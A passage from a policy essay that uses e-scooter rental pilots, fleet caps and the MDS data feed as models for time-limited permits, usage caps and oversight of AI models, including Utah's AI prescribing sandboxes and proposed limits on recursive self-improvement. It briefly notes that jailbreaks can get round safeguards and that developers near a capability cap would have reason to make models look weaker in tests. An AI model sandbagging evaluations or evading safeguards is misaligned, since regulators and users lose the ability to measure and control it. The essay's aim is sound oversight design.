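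England ran a much larger experiment. British law treats electric scooters as motor vehicles, and riding a private one on a public road was illegal. In July 2020 the Department for Transport changed the rules so that councils could host rental trials, at first for twelve months. Trials opened in more than 30 areas, and people had made about 14.5 million trips by the end of 2021.

That should have been enough trips to measure risk well, but the police figures on scooter collisions did not reliably separate hired scooters from private ones ridden illegally. Those figures recorded 1,434 casualties in Great Britain in 2021, including ten deaths. The national evaluation, published in December 2022, drew mainly on operators' trip data, surveys and interviews. It could describe who rode and why, but it had no matched set of towns without scooters to show what would have happened anyway. Riders most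 often said the scooter had replaced a walk.

None of these pilots had a limit set in advance, such as an injury rate above which scooters would have to be removed. In 2018 nobody knew what rate to expect, and an arbitrary threshold might have been worse than none. But this excuses only the first pilot, because by 2020 a city could have based a limit on the injury rates in Portland and Chicago.

AI developers could run better experiments than cities. A company that hosts its model can give the new version to a random tenth of accounts and leave everyone else on the old one, then compare complaints, account bans or medical emergencies between the two groups. A permit could require this experiment and state in advance what difference would end the pilot. The comparison would work best for harms to users, because a stranger who loses money to an AI-written scam doesn't know which version wrote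 it.

### Paris let the date pass and England moved it

Paris used an expiry date to end scooter rental altogether. Lime, Dott and Tier operated about 15,000 scooters there under city contracts that ended on 31 August 2023. That April, Mayor Anne Hidalgo held a public vote on whether to keep rental scooters and promised to follow the result. About 89% voted against them, but turnout was about 7.5%, so fewer than 7% of registered voters voted to remove the scooters.

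Paris let the contracts lapse, and the rental scooters were gone by September. The companies moved many of them to other cities and kept renting out bicycles in Paris. People could still ride their own scooters.

Supporters of the companies had a fair complaint about the turnout, and about a ballot that offered no middle option such as stricter parking rules. Still, Paris could carry out the decision easily because the contracts were expiring. It did not have to show that any company had breached its contract, or explain to a court why it would no longer allow the scooters. Cancelling the contracts early would have been harder. Non-renewal is therefore the strongest power that an expiry date gives a regulator, even though Paris is a poor model for gathering the evidence.

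In England, the scooter trials were meant to finish in 2021. Ministers moved the end date to March 2022, then November 2022, May 2024, May 2026 and May 2028. In 2022 they announced a transport bill that would have created permanent rules for scooters, but never introduced it. Each time the end date approached, ministers had to either ban a service that many towns had come to rely on or extend the trial again. The trials were supposed to inform a decision, but the extensions allowed ministers to keep postponing it.

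Extensions can be reasonable. A regulator may need more data, and the English trials kept conditions in place that an unregulated market would have lacked. But when a company can expect another extension, it no longer has to make much of a case for staying, so the expiry date loses its main advantage.

The same could easily happen with AI. By the end of a six-month permit, other companies may have built customer service, medical software or payroll systems on the model. Individual users get attached too. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days, even though it had wanted to retire the model. A regulator that let a permit expire would face the same anger, along with lobbying from the developer.

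Non-renewal would be more believable if the permit required the developer to keep an earlier approved model available for customers to return to, and if the law limited the number of extensions.

### How long an AI pilot would have to run

Suppose a new model runs for a month and nothing terrible happens. How much does that prove?

If each session has a chance *p* of an incident, and what happens in one session does not affect another, the chance of getting through *n* sessions with no incidents is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = 3.00, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, *n* sessions would pass with no incidents less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

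To show that incidents happen in fewer than one in a million sessions, a regulator therefore needs about 3 million sessions without an incident, or 30 days at 100,000 sessions a day. A single incident would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the pilot would need about 4.7 million sessions to support the same claim.

| Incident rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time at 100,000 sessions a day |
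|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | More than 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 82 years |

A pilot can reveal fairly common harms quickly. If a model gave dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 sessions, and somebody checked the sessions, a regulator could find out within days. Scooter pilots were useful for the same reason, since an injury every few thousand trips shows up quickly. But even 700,369 trips without a death would have shown only that deaths were rarer than about one in 233,000 trips.

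The table shows that no practical permit would last long enough to rule out rare harms. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting more people use the model, since a pilot with 100 million sessions a day would reach 300 million in three days. But this would defeat the purpose of a pilot, because ruling out a disaster at a given rate takes three times as many sessions as it takes, on average, to cause one. If a model caused a mass-casualty event once in 100 million sessions, a pilot of 300 million sessions would be expected to cause three.

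Undetected incidents mean a pilot has to run longer. If monitors catch only one incident in ten, a regulator needs ten times as many clean sessions to support the same claim, or 300 days instead of 30. The regulator would also have to know this detection rate, which is hard to measure when most incidents go unseen. Portland could at least compare its 43 collision reports with the clinic records and see that the reports alone missed a great deal. AI regulators have no equivalent of emergency room records for the victims of AI-written phishing emails.

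A pilot can also miss harms that are slow to appear. If a harm usually takes six months to appear, a 30-day pilot will probably show no sign of it, however harmful the model is. In a twelve-month pilot, only sessions from roughly the first half would have had time to reveal it. Flawed code might sit in a company's software for a year before an attacker finds it, and a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot may not look like an incident on any particular day.

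The assumption of independence is also doubtful because people learn. Millions of ordinary sessions can pass safely until one person finds a way around the safeguards and posts it online, and thousands of people may then try it in an afternoon. The earlier sessions were evidence about users who did not know the workaround. Scooter riders adapt too, as Chicago's declining ridership suggests, but they rarely look for ways to make the scooter crash. Screening the pilot's users adds another bias, since the trusted partners who previewed GPT-5.6 are presumably not the people most likely to misuse it.

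Developers often replace a model within months, so a six-month permit could outlast the product it covers. If every update restarted the pilot, few models would complete one, and developers might put off safety fixes to avoid a restart. But if updates never restarted it, a company could earn its permit with a cautious model and then swap in a stronger one. A sensible rule would let developers make small fixes by notifying the regulator, and would restart the pilot when a new model scores much higher on tests of dangerous abilities. Data from the old model would still be useful as a baseline.

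So a month is a reasonable minimum for harms that are common, quick and visible. Three to six months would catch some slower harms and give people time to probe the safeguards. The arithmetic doesn't support using a pilot to show that a model won't help cause a catastrophe. That evidence has to come from testing before release, where evaluators can attempt a dangerous task thousands of times without anyone getting hurt.

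### Utah's staged permits

Utah already runs time-limited permits for AI, though for narrow medical uses and not for frontier models as such. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had approved an acne service from Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review. State law normally leaves prescribing to licensed clinicians, but an agreement between the company and the state relaxes specified rules for a limited time. This arrangement is known as a regulatory sandbox.

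ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample once a week. The AI can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

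The Utah Department of Commerce's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months from the day the service opens. The company must follow the methods and safety measures in its proposal, and every party must sign any amendment to the proposal. In principle, this deals with the problem of a model changing halfway through, provided the proposal describes the model closely enough for a replacement to count as an amendment. The company also cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

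Utah's general rules fix several weaknesses in the scooter pilots. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can get at most two twelve-month extensions, neither of them automatic. The office can end a pilot at any time for any reason. Prescribing pilots also typically have a pass mark, which Portland and Chicago lacked. The tool must reach a set rate of agreement with the doctors checking it before review loosens, and a company that misses its benchmark stays at its current level of review.

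If 100 patients pass through a stage without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious errors. After 500 such patients, the bound is 0.6%. Those rates would be alarming for a drug that can kill, but they are tolerable for acne cream, where most bad reactions are mild and stop when the patient stops using it. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but that figure measures ordinary performance and is little help in assessing rare mistakes. By early December 2026, two months into the pilot, neither the company nor the state appeared to have published results from it.

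An older pilot gives a better idea of how these permits work in practice. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays figures that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company has said publicly that its system agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. But reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is about one in 180 if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, and a higher rate if they reviewed fewer.

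Both claims can be true, because a flag does not mean that a patient was injured. Harm from an outdated prescription may also take a long time to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this objection in an April letter, warning that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board also complained that nobody had consulted it before the pilot went ahead. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state now presents new proposals to a working group of the board.

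The state also tightened the terms while the pilot was running. Doctronic's review was originally due to loosen after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, so a good record with blood pressure pills does not loosen the review of asthma drugs. The state removed two drugs from the approved list as well. An advantage of the pilot format is that these changes did not need a vote in the legislature. Regulators could similarly loosen the limits in a frontier permit separately for coding, medical advice and biology.

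Evaluation has been weaker. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticized the lack of any plan for independent assessment. The state has since said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals, but in November 2026 it was still reviewing Doctronic's own figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. The state's published dates for the pilot were October 2025 to October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described it as still running on 1 December. The pilot therefore seems to have passed its first expiry date before the state had finished checking the first year's results, which is uncomfortably close to what happened in England.

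Draft legislation the state posted in November would keep this kind of AI on temporary agreements. Under the draft, checking a sample of prescriptions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review by a clinician. Nolla's second and third stages would therefore need a sandbox agreement, however well the AI performed. The current limit of two extensions gives a company at most three years. If the legislature has not changed the underlying rule by then, the exemption ends and the work goes back to doctors.

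## Caps: limiting scooters and limiting AI use

Utah's prescribing pilots limit exposure partly by counting patients. Cities did the same with scooters, most simply by writing a maximum number into the permit. A fixed fleet cap is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but officials have to guess the number at first, and a bad guess stays in force until they change it.

### Fixed caps and moving caps

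San Francisco began with a fixed cap and raised it in steps. In April 2019, halfway through the pilot, SFMTA's *Midpoint Evaluation For Powered Scooter Share Pilot* (2019) reported that Scoot and Skip were generally complying with their permits, and the agency set conditions for each to expand beyond its first 625 scooters. According to Axios' *S.F. scooter pilot has some encouraging results* (2019), each company could add 175 scooters if it signed up 150 people for its low-income plan, and could double its original fleet if it signed up 500. SFBay's *Hundreds more electric scooters could soon land on SF streets* lists further conditions, including a requirement that a company have at least 425 of its 625 scooters available on 25 days out of any 30.

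By 2021 the list of criteria had grown. Spin, which San Francisco had turned away in 2018, now had a permit and wanted to go from 1,500 scooters to 2,000. SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Program Permit Second Fleet Expansion* (2021) responds to that request and sets out eight criteria, including service to outlying neighbourhoods, a database of complaints and a target of one low-income subscriber for every two scooters. Spin met all but one, growth in the use of its adaptive scooters for disabled riders. The agency approved the increase anyway because the pandemic had made that target unreasonable.

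None of the eight criteria concerned how often people rode each scooter. Santa Monica put that question at the centre of its dynamic cap, using a measure called utilisation:

utilisation = trips ÷ (vehicles × days)

Suppose people take 96,000 trips in 30 days on an operator's 1,000 scooters. Utilisation is 96,000 ÷ (1,000 × 30), or 3.2 trips per scooter per day. In San José, that would be enough for the operator to request a larger fleet. The City of San José's *Shared Micro-Mobility Permit Administrative Regulations* (2021) allow an operator 1,000 devices and let it ask for more if it averages three rides a day on each, though officials also consider its performance and public safety.

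The City of Santa Monica's *Second Shared Mobility Device Pilot Program Administrative Regulations* (2021) allowed growth only if utilisation would stay at or above four trips per scooter per day, and meeting that threshold did not entitle a company to more scooters. In the example, where the threshold is three, 3,200 trips a day would support 1,066 scooters, so the operator could add only 66 unless the new scooters attracted new riders. Santa Monica also reviewed utilisation every month and could lower a company's cap, and the company then had seven days to make the cuts.

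The number of trips per vehicle depends on which vehicles the city counts. The City of Santa Monica reported 2,673,819 trips in the year to September 2019, or about 7,300 a day. Late in that pilot the companies could put out 3,250 devices, but LAist reported that only about 2,250 were available on an average day. That works out to roughly 3.3 daily trips per available device, or roughly 2.3 per permitted device. With a threshold of 3, the cap would go up if the city counted available devices, but a cut would be justified if it counted permitted ones. The 2021 rules counted every device on the street, including broken ones, so a company could not improve its score by switching off scooters and leaving them there.

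In July 2019, Santa Monica raised some of its scooter caps and lowered others. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that Lyft had asked for more scooters in November, February and March, and that the city refused each time because Lyft's utilisation was too low. In June its utilisation reached 4.7 rides per scooter per day, and the city allowed it 500 more. Lyft may have improved its service, but demand for scooters at the beach is also higher in June than in February. The company had complained that a small fleet put it at a disadvantage. This is plausible, since people who rarely find a company's scooter nearby may stop opening its app, and the resulting low utilisation would keep the fleet small.

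The same decision cut Bird's fleet from 750 scooters to 500, for a different reason. City staff said Bird placed and maintained its scooters badly, drew far more complaints than its rivals and sent data with persistent anomalies.

### A busy scooter is not a safe one

Utilisation is a sensible measure of clutter, because a scooter that nobody rides takes up sidewalk without serving anyone, but it does not measure safety. At the rate found in Portland's pilot, about one clinic visit per 4,400 trips, the 96,000 trips in the example would lead to about 22 clinic visits a month. If the operator's fleet grew to 1,500 with the same utilisation, the number would rise to about 33. An operator whose scooters had bad brakes could pass the test just as easily, as long as people kept riding them.

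A utilisation rule can also lead a company to remove scooters from poorer districts. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 scooters are downtown and average 3.8 trips a day, while the other 200 are in outlying districts and average 0.8. The fleet averages 3.2. If the threshold were 3.5, the company could meet it by removing the 200 outlying scooters, which serve the districts with the fewest alternatives.

Some cities therefore set conditions on companies' conduct. San Francisco went furthest. By the end of 2021, it was making fleet growth depend on how quickly companies responded to problems and how many citations they received per device, according to slides from SFMTA (2022). Citations per device is a useful measure because a company can't improve it just by attracting more riders, but it depends on inspectors looking for violations.

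### What the caps changed

Complaints about sidewalk riding and bad parking fell significantly in San Francisco during the first half of its pilot, according to SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation*. The cap probably helped, but the evaluation credits built-in locks, which riders use to secure scooters to a bike rack or similar fixture. By the end of the first permits, every scooter had one. SFMTA's *Moving Down the Path With E Scooters* reports that this "effectively eliminated" most parking problems, though it increased demand for bike racks. The agency allowed up to 4,000 scooters in the next round of permits, more than three times the original number.

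Seattle's experience also suggests that parking behaviour matters more than fleet size. The Seattle Department of Transportation found that the share of scooters obstructing sidewalks and paths fell from 21% to 8% during the city's pilot. At the lower rate, a fleet about 2.6 times as large would put the same number of scooters in the way. But a city that sets no cap may end up removing scooters altogether. Dallas's early permits didn't limit the number of companies or vehicles, according to Transportation for America, a transport advocacy group. The city ordered all rental scooters off its streets in 2020 after complaints, and limited fleets when it let companies return in 2023.

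The evidence on safety is weaker. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that collisions in Santa Monica fell by 29% between summer 2018, just before the pilot's cap took effect, and summer 2019. But the new permit changed many things besides fleet size. The police figures behind that comparison also imply only one crash per 67,000 trips. That is about a fifteenth of the rate at which Portland's riders went to clinics with injuries, so the police figures almost certainly miss most injuries.

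Caps affected availability less than one might expect, because companies often deployed fewer scooters than they were allowed. In the first nine months of Santa Monica's second pilot, operators had an average of 1,563 devices available, well under the cap, and riders took 602,304 trips, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported. That is about 1.4 trips per device per day. Strictly enforcing the threshold of four would have cut the fleet to about 550 devices during a pandemic slump and made scooters harder to find, so the city's discretion to ignore its own formula was useful. San Francisco kept a citywide ceiling of 10,000, but by 2024 individual permits allowed its two remaining operators only 5,500 between them, according to SFMTA.

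A low cap seems to have made it harder to serve poorer districts. Streetsblog (2019) reported a worry that companies with only 625 scooters each would concentrate on downtown. A fifth of that fleet is 125 scooters, which is not many to spread across the hilly southeast of San Francisco. Of the riders the agency surveyed, 68% had incomes above $100,000, though a Skip spokesperson warned that they might not be typical.

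To remedy this, the agency added a downtown limit and neighbourhood minimums to the fleet cap. Spin's 2021 permit allowed at most 600 of its 2,000 scooters in the downtown core and required at least 102 in Bayview, Hunters Point and Visitacion Valley. These rules still allowed about 154 scooters per square mile downtown and required only about 20 per square mile in those neighbourhoods.

Caps mattered more to the companies than fees, as the head of the Los Angeles transport department said in 2018 (Streetsblog, 2018). Santa Monica then charged $130 per device per year. The average ride there lasted 14 minutes, which cost $3.10 at launch prices. A scooter making four such trips a day earned $12.40 a day and covered its annual fee in eleven days, before other costs. At that rate, permission for another 500 scooters could bring in $6,200 a day in fares.

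It is harder to tell whether caps made companies less profitable. Bird, Lime and Jump raised their prices during Santa Monica's first pilot, as one would expect when supply is limited, but Lyft, which was also capped, did not. By 2024 two of the second pilot's four operators had left, reducing the permitted fleet from 2,200 devices to 1,400, according to the City of Santa Monica. Riders took 125,736 trips in the first quarter of that year, or about one a day for each remaining device. With so few riders, a higher cap would not have rescued a struggling company.

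### What an AI cap should count

A utilisation rule would make little sense for AI, because an idle model does not get in anyone's way as an idle scooter does, and heavy use of a model shows only that people want it. A cap that rises or falls with a company's conduct does carry over to AI, but a regulator has to decide what to count before writing one.

A poor choice of what to cap encourages evasion. San Francisco's permits covered scooters rented by the hour or less, so in 2019 Bird began renting them to San Franciscans by the month, to keep at home. Streetsblog called this a workaround. AI companies would have more ways to avoid a cap, because software is easier to reconfigure than scooters.

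A cap on AI use could limit tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. Developers already count tokens to bill business customers. They could also count the tools connected to a model, such as a web browser or a payment system, or try to measure autonomy, meaning how much a model does before a person checks its work.

| Unit | Who can measure it | How someone could evade it | Harm it limits best |
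|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The developer, though a business customer may have thousands of users behind one account | Sharing accounts | Bad advice and other harms to users themselves |
| Sessions | The developer | Making each session longer | Frequent mistakes in ordinary use |
| Tokens | The developer, from billing records | Giving routine steps to another model | Bulk misuse, such as mass phishing |
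| Computing power | The developer and its cloud provider | Making the model more efficient | Very large jobs, including AI research |
| Permitted tasks | The developer, using software that screens requests | Disguising a task or splitting it up | Severe misuse in a named field, such as biology |
| Connected tools | The developer for its own tools, the customer for others | Having a person or a script carry out the model's instructions | Damage the model does directly, such as deleting files |
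| Autonomy | The developer and the customer, imperfectly | Approving everything without reading it | Errors and misbehaviour that build up unnoticed |

The first four limit how much people use a model. They are relatively easy to measure, but each counts a recipe for soup the same as a plan to break into a hospital's computers. The last three limit what a model can do, which is closer to the danger but harder to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that either kind of cap, when set on one model, may miss what a whole system can do, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. Regulating uses instead can burden every business that adopts AI, which may discourage adoption.

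Autonomy is probably the most important item in the table and the least settled. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, one federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let government evaluators ask developers how much of their AI development happens without human review and how they estimated it. Their answers would at least provide some numbers, but people who approve 500 actions an hour are reviewing very little, even though a log would record 500 approvals.

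These caps also work only if the developer can slow its model down when use reaches the limit. The proposed Kill Switch Act would require developers to remain able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [their models] down", according to an article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's site.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

The expected harm from a model is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance that a use goes wrong, multiplied by the severity when it does:

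expected harm = uses × rate × severity

Suppose one use in 10,000 gives bad advice that costs somebody $50. Ten million uses would cause about 1,000 such mistakes, or $50,000 of harm. A cap of one million uses would reduce this to about 100 mistakes and $5,000. The exact number would vary by chance, but about 95% of the time it would be between 80 and 120 mistakes. The regulator can therefore choose roughly how much harm to tolerate and set the cap to match.

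Now suppose one use in a billion contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The expected harm from ten million uses is $100 million, and the same cap again cuts it by nine tenths, to $10 million. But the actual harm would be either zero or $10 billion. The cap lowers the chance of a disaster from about one in a hundred to one in a thousand, but it doesn't reduce the loss if one happens.

Uses also differ in ways that the formula leaves out. For severe misuse, who has access matters much more than how many people do. Suppose one person in a million both wants to cause a disaster and could do so with the model's help. Ten million users would include about ten such people. A cap that admitted one million of those users at random would still have a 63% chance of admitting at least one of the ten. Admitting only a hundred carefully chosen organizations would keep almost all such people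 out.

Limiting a model's tools or autonomy can also make its mistakes less severe, which capping the number of users cannot do. If a model can draft a bank transfer but not send it, a person has a chance to catch an expensive mistake before the money moves.

### Previews for trusted partners

Developers already cap access by choosing who gets it. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. Anthropic had done something similar on its own initiative in April 2026, when it announced Mythos but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

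Project Glasswing therefore capped both users and permitted tasks. This suits the danger better than a token limit would, since one good attack on a widely used program might need relatively few tokens. But finding a flaw to repair it is almost the same work as finding one to exploit, so a developer would struggle to tell from the requests alone whether an employee of a trusted partner planned to misuse the model. Another weakness is that Anthropic chose the partners and could expand the list whenever it liked, as if Bird had set its own fleet cap.

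A permit could keep the useful part of this arrangement while making the conditions for expansion public. San Francisco's later criteria suggest two measures: how long the developer takes to shut down an abusive account, and how many confirmed cases of misuse it has per million sessions. If both stayed low for a month, the developer could admit more users. If either rose, the developer would have to reduce the number of users.

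The second measure is flawed because a developer that looks hard for misuse will confirm more of it than one that doesn't look. Outside auditors could instead examine a random sample of sessions from every developer. This would make the results comparable, but the people in the sample would lose some privacy.

### Caps on AI that builds AI

The newest proposals would cap development, which a limit on customers does not restrict. They mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations in November 2026 that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

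State senator Josh Becker then introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with the state attorney general as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs, but he did not name them.

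This is a dynamic cap, and the quarterly review makes sense in an industry that replaces its models within months. Companies would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Santa Monica likewise checked companies' ridership claims against its own data feed before changing the size of a fleet.

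But a cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement lets the amount grow with the company's total. A company with 100 units and a 10% cap may use 10 units. If it builds more data centres and reaches 300 units, it may use 30 under the same cap. More efficient methods would also let it make more progress with each unit. A cap on the amount used for self-improvement would stop that amount from growing with the total, but it would not limit the gains from efficiency.

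Classifying the work by purpose would be harder than measuring it. When an AI system fixes a bug in software that a company uses both to serve customers and to train models, the company could reasonably count the computing power under either purpose, and would presumably choose the one without a cap. The waiting period is less affected by this problem, because the date on which a company first uses a new model for training is easier to establish than the purpose of every job.

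A cap of zero would be a ban. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers described their wider package as establishing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a federal ban that would last until safeguards exist. A ban avoids arguments about the right percentage but makes the definition of self-improvement even more important, since any work that meets it would be illegal.

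The SAFE AI Act draft in Congress leaves more to the regulator. Under the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limiting inputs would resemble the California cap. Limiting capability growth would address the danger more directly, but it would require an agreed way to measure capabilities. A company near its limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker in tests, and scores can jump when somebody finds a better way to prompt the same model. The Institute for Security and Technology complained that another proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist", and a growth limit would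 rely on such methods even more.

Growth limits and usage caps can have opposite effects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving people free to use current, safe AI applications. A usage cap on its own would restrict the public's access to today's model while letting the company work on the next one. Someone mainly worried about scams and bad medical advice should prefer the usage cap, while someone mainly worried about losing control of AI should prefer the treaty, if countries could be persuaded to sign it.

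### Who gets the rationed access

Capping the use of a valuable product means deciding who goes without it. A developer allowed to serve only a thousand customers will probably choose large companies that pay well and have security teams. Small businesses, independent researchers and people in poorer countries would have to wait, while their richer competitors used the better model to get further ahead. Project Glasswing partly supports this objection to caps, since its launch partners included several of the world's most valuable companies.

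One reply is that a permit can reserve places. San Francisco made fleet growth depend partly on low-income subscriptions. Spin, with 1,500 scooters, needed 750 such subscribers, and the agency found that it had met the target. Portland also required a low-income fare but did not tie growth to enrolment, and its companies signed up only 43 people between them. The two programmes differed in length and in many other ways, but companies seem to try harder to enrol people when fleet growth depends on it. An AI permit could similarly let a developer expand only after giving access to a set number of, say, small hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software.

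Reserved places don't always help the groups they are meant for. A scooter subscriber might never ride, and a small hospital with nobody to run the model gains little from permission to use it. The permit's terms would have to be based on actual use by those groups, or include funding for some help.

Capping tasks instead of users would avoid much of the rationing. Everyone could use the new model for ordinary writing and programming, but only vetted users could use it to find security flaws or design viruses. This depends on the developer being able to block the restricted tasks for everyone else. The jailbreak that led to the action against Anthropic in June shows why a regulator might not want to rely on those blocks alone.

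Supporters of caps can also argue that the unfairness would be temporary. A head start of a few weeks for people who defend power grids and hospitals seems easy to justify. A longer one becomes harder to justify as it approaches several months, especially if the favoured customers are using the model to win business rather than to fix flaws. The permit should therefore set an end date for the preview and state what early users may use the model for.

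## The data feed: what scooter companies sent and what AI companies could send

To enforce a cap, a city has to know how many scooters are on its streets, and in early 2018 only the companies knew. The Los Angeles transport department, LADOT, dealt with this by creating the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a data format that operators use to report vehicle status and trips to cities. The Open Mobility Foundation, a non-profit whose members include cities and companies, has maintained MDS since November 2019.

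It is unclear how many cities use MDS. POLIS (2026), a network of European cities, counts more than 1,200 cities and public agencies, while the project's own list has almost 100. The format now covers more than scooters. Version 2.0, released in May 2023, supported new kinds of transport (Open Mobility Foundation, *Release 2023-12-18*, 2023). Version 2.1 was awaiting final approval in May 2026, when Schnuerle's *Agenda May 7* (2026) listed some new uses, such as sending digital boundaries from Seattle's 911 service to driverless taxis.

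### One ride in Los Angeles

The timing rules in LADOT's *MDS API Technical Compliance Overview* (2020) make it possible to follow a single ride. Before a scooter reaches the street, the operator registers it with the city. When a worker sets it down on the sidewalk, the operator reports a drop-off. From then on the scooter counts towards the operator's cap, whether it is available, reserved, on a trip or out of service.

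A rider then unlocks the scooter with the company's app. Within five seconds, the operator must tell the city that the trip has started and send the time, the location and a trip ID. When the rider locks the scooter, the operator must report that within five seconds too. The operator can send the route up to 24 hours after the trip, but it must include at least one location for every 30 metres travelled within the city.

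The city's database now holds two kinds of record. The table lists their main fields in version 1 of the Open Mobility Foundation's *Mobility Data Specification*.

| Record | Main required fields | Some optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle event | Operator, vehicle, type of event, vehicle's new state, time, location, battery charge, trip ID if there is a trip | Number of a related complaint |
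| Trip | Operator, vehicle, trip ID, start and end times, duration in seconds, distance in metres, full route, accuracy of the locations | Photo of the parked vehicle, standard price, price paid |

Someone who rides from the same house to the same clinic every Tuesday may be easy to identify from the route alone, even though neither record contains a name. This risk led to lawsuits.

Other rules allowed more time. The standard lets the near-live feed lag by up to five minutes, and Metro Nashville's *Shared Urban Mobility Device RFP Data Reqs and Specs* (2021) asked for a location at least every 30 seconds. An early version of MDS had a five-second rule for location data, which the developers removed in April 2019, according to the Open Mobility Foundation's *Releases*.

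Cities also send data to the companies. Under the policy part of the Open Mobility Foundation's *Mobility Data Specification*, a city publishes its rules in a form that a company's software can read and apply. A rule might allow between 500 and 3,000 scooters in the city, limit their speed to 10 mph downtown, or charge 25 cents for each trip that ends there. The city must publish a rule at least 20 minutes before it takes effect. The city can publish its helmet law in the same format, but scooter data generally can't show whether riders obey it.

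Los Angeles also had a way to verify the companies' reports. An inspector would find a scooter on the street, compare it with its status in the feed, and rent it. After riding for more than six minutes and 1,200 feet, the inspector locked the scooter and checked that the city had received both the start and the end of the trip. A day later, the inspector checked whether the city had received the route.

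### What cities did with the data

The simplest use of the feed was counting. Smart Cities Dive reported that it let Los Angeles staff quickly see whether companies were staying within their vehicle limits and serving the districts they were supposed to. Staff on foot could hardly have counted thousands of scooters that moved several times a day.

New York used the data more ambitiously in its East Bronx pilot, which began in August 2021. NYC DOT's *East Bronx Shared E-Scooter Pilot Final Report* (2022) describes how the city and a contractor, Blue Systems, calculated riders' speeds from the locations in the feed. They were also developing an automatic check for scooters that had stood in one place too long.

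New York could not enforce one of its safety rules with the standard data fields alone. The rule limited new riders to 10 mph for their first three trips and kept them off scooters overnight. The city had to know which trips belonged to the same person, so it made the companies add an anonymous ID for each user. The ID also made the data more sensitive, because anyone holding the data could connect a rider's trips. An AI regulator that wanted to catch people who split a dangerous project across several conversations would face the same trade-off between enforcement and privacy.

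Cities also hoped the data would help them plan bike lanes. In the first part of New York's pilot area, 14% of scooter trips took place on streets with bike lanes or similar facilities, although only 8% of streets had a dedicated lane. NYC DOT called the effect on riders' routes modest. It had also chosen nine street projects in anticipation of more riders, so those choices didn't come from the feed. The trip maps did show heavy use of some roads without lanes, which are reasonable candidates for new ones.

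Live data may have had more effect on how quickly cities changed their rules. In *Lessons from the Regulation of E-scooters through the MDS Standard*, a case study, Rudmark, Sandberg and Watson (2023) found that rich real-time data changes how quickly policy is revised. A city that can see within a week whether a new parking zone works has less reason to wait for an annual review.

### What the data missed

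LADOT (2018) expected its software might soon stop riders from ending a trip outside a proper parking area. New York tried this on busy streets, where riders had to leave scooters inside marked corrals. The operators generally claimed their equipment could locate a scooter to within a metre, but New York found that the error was typically larger. With an error of two metres, a scooter blocking a wheelchair ramp can appear to be parked beside a bike rack.

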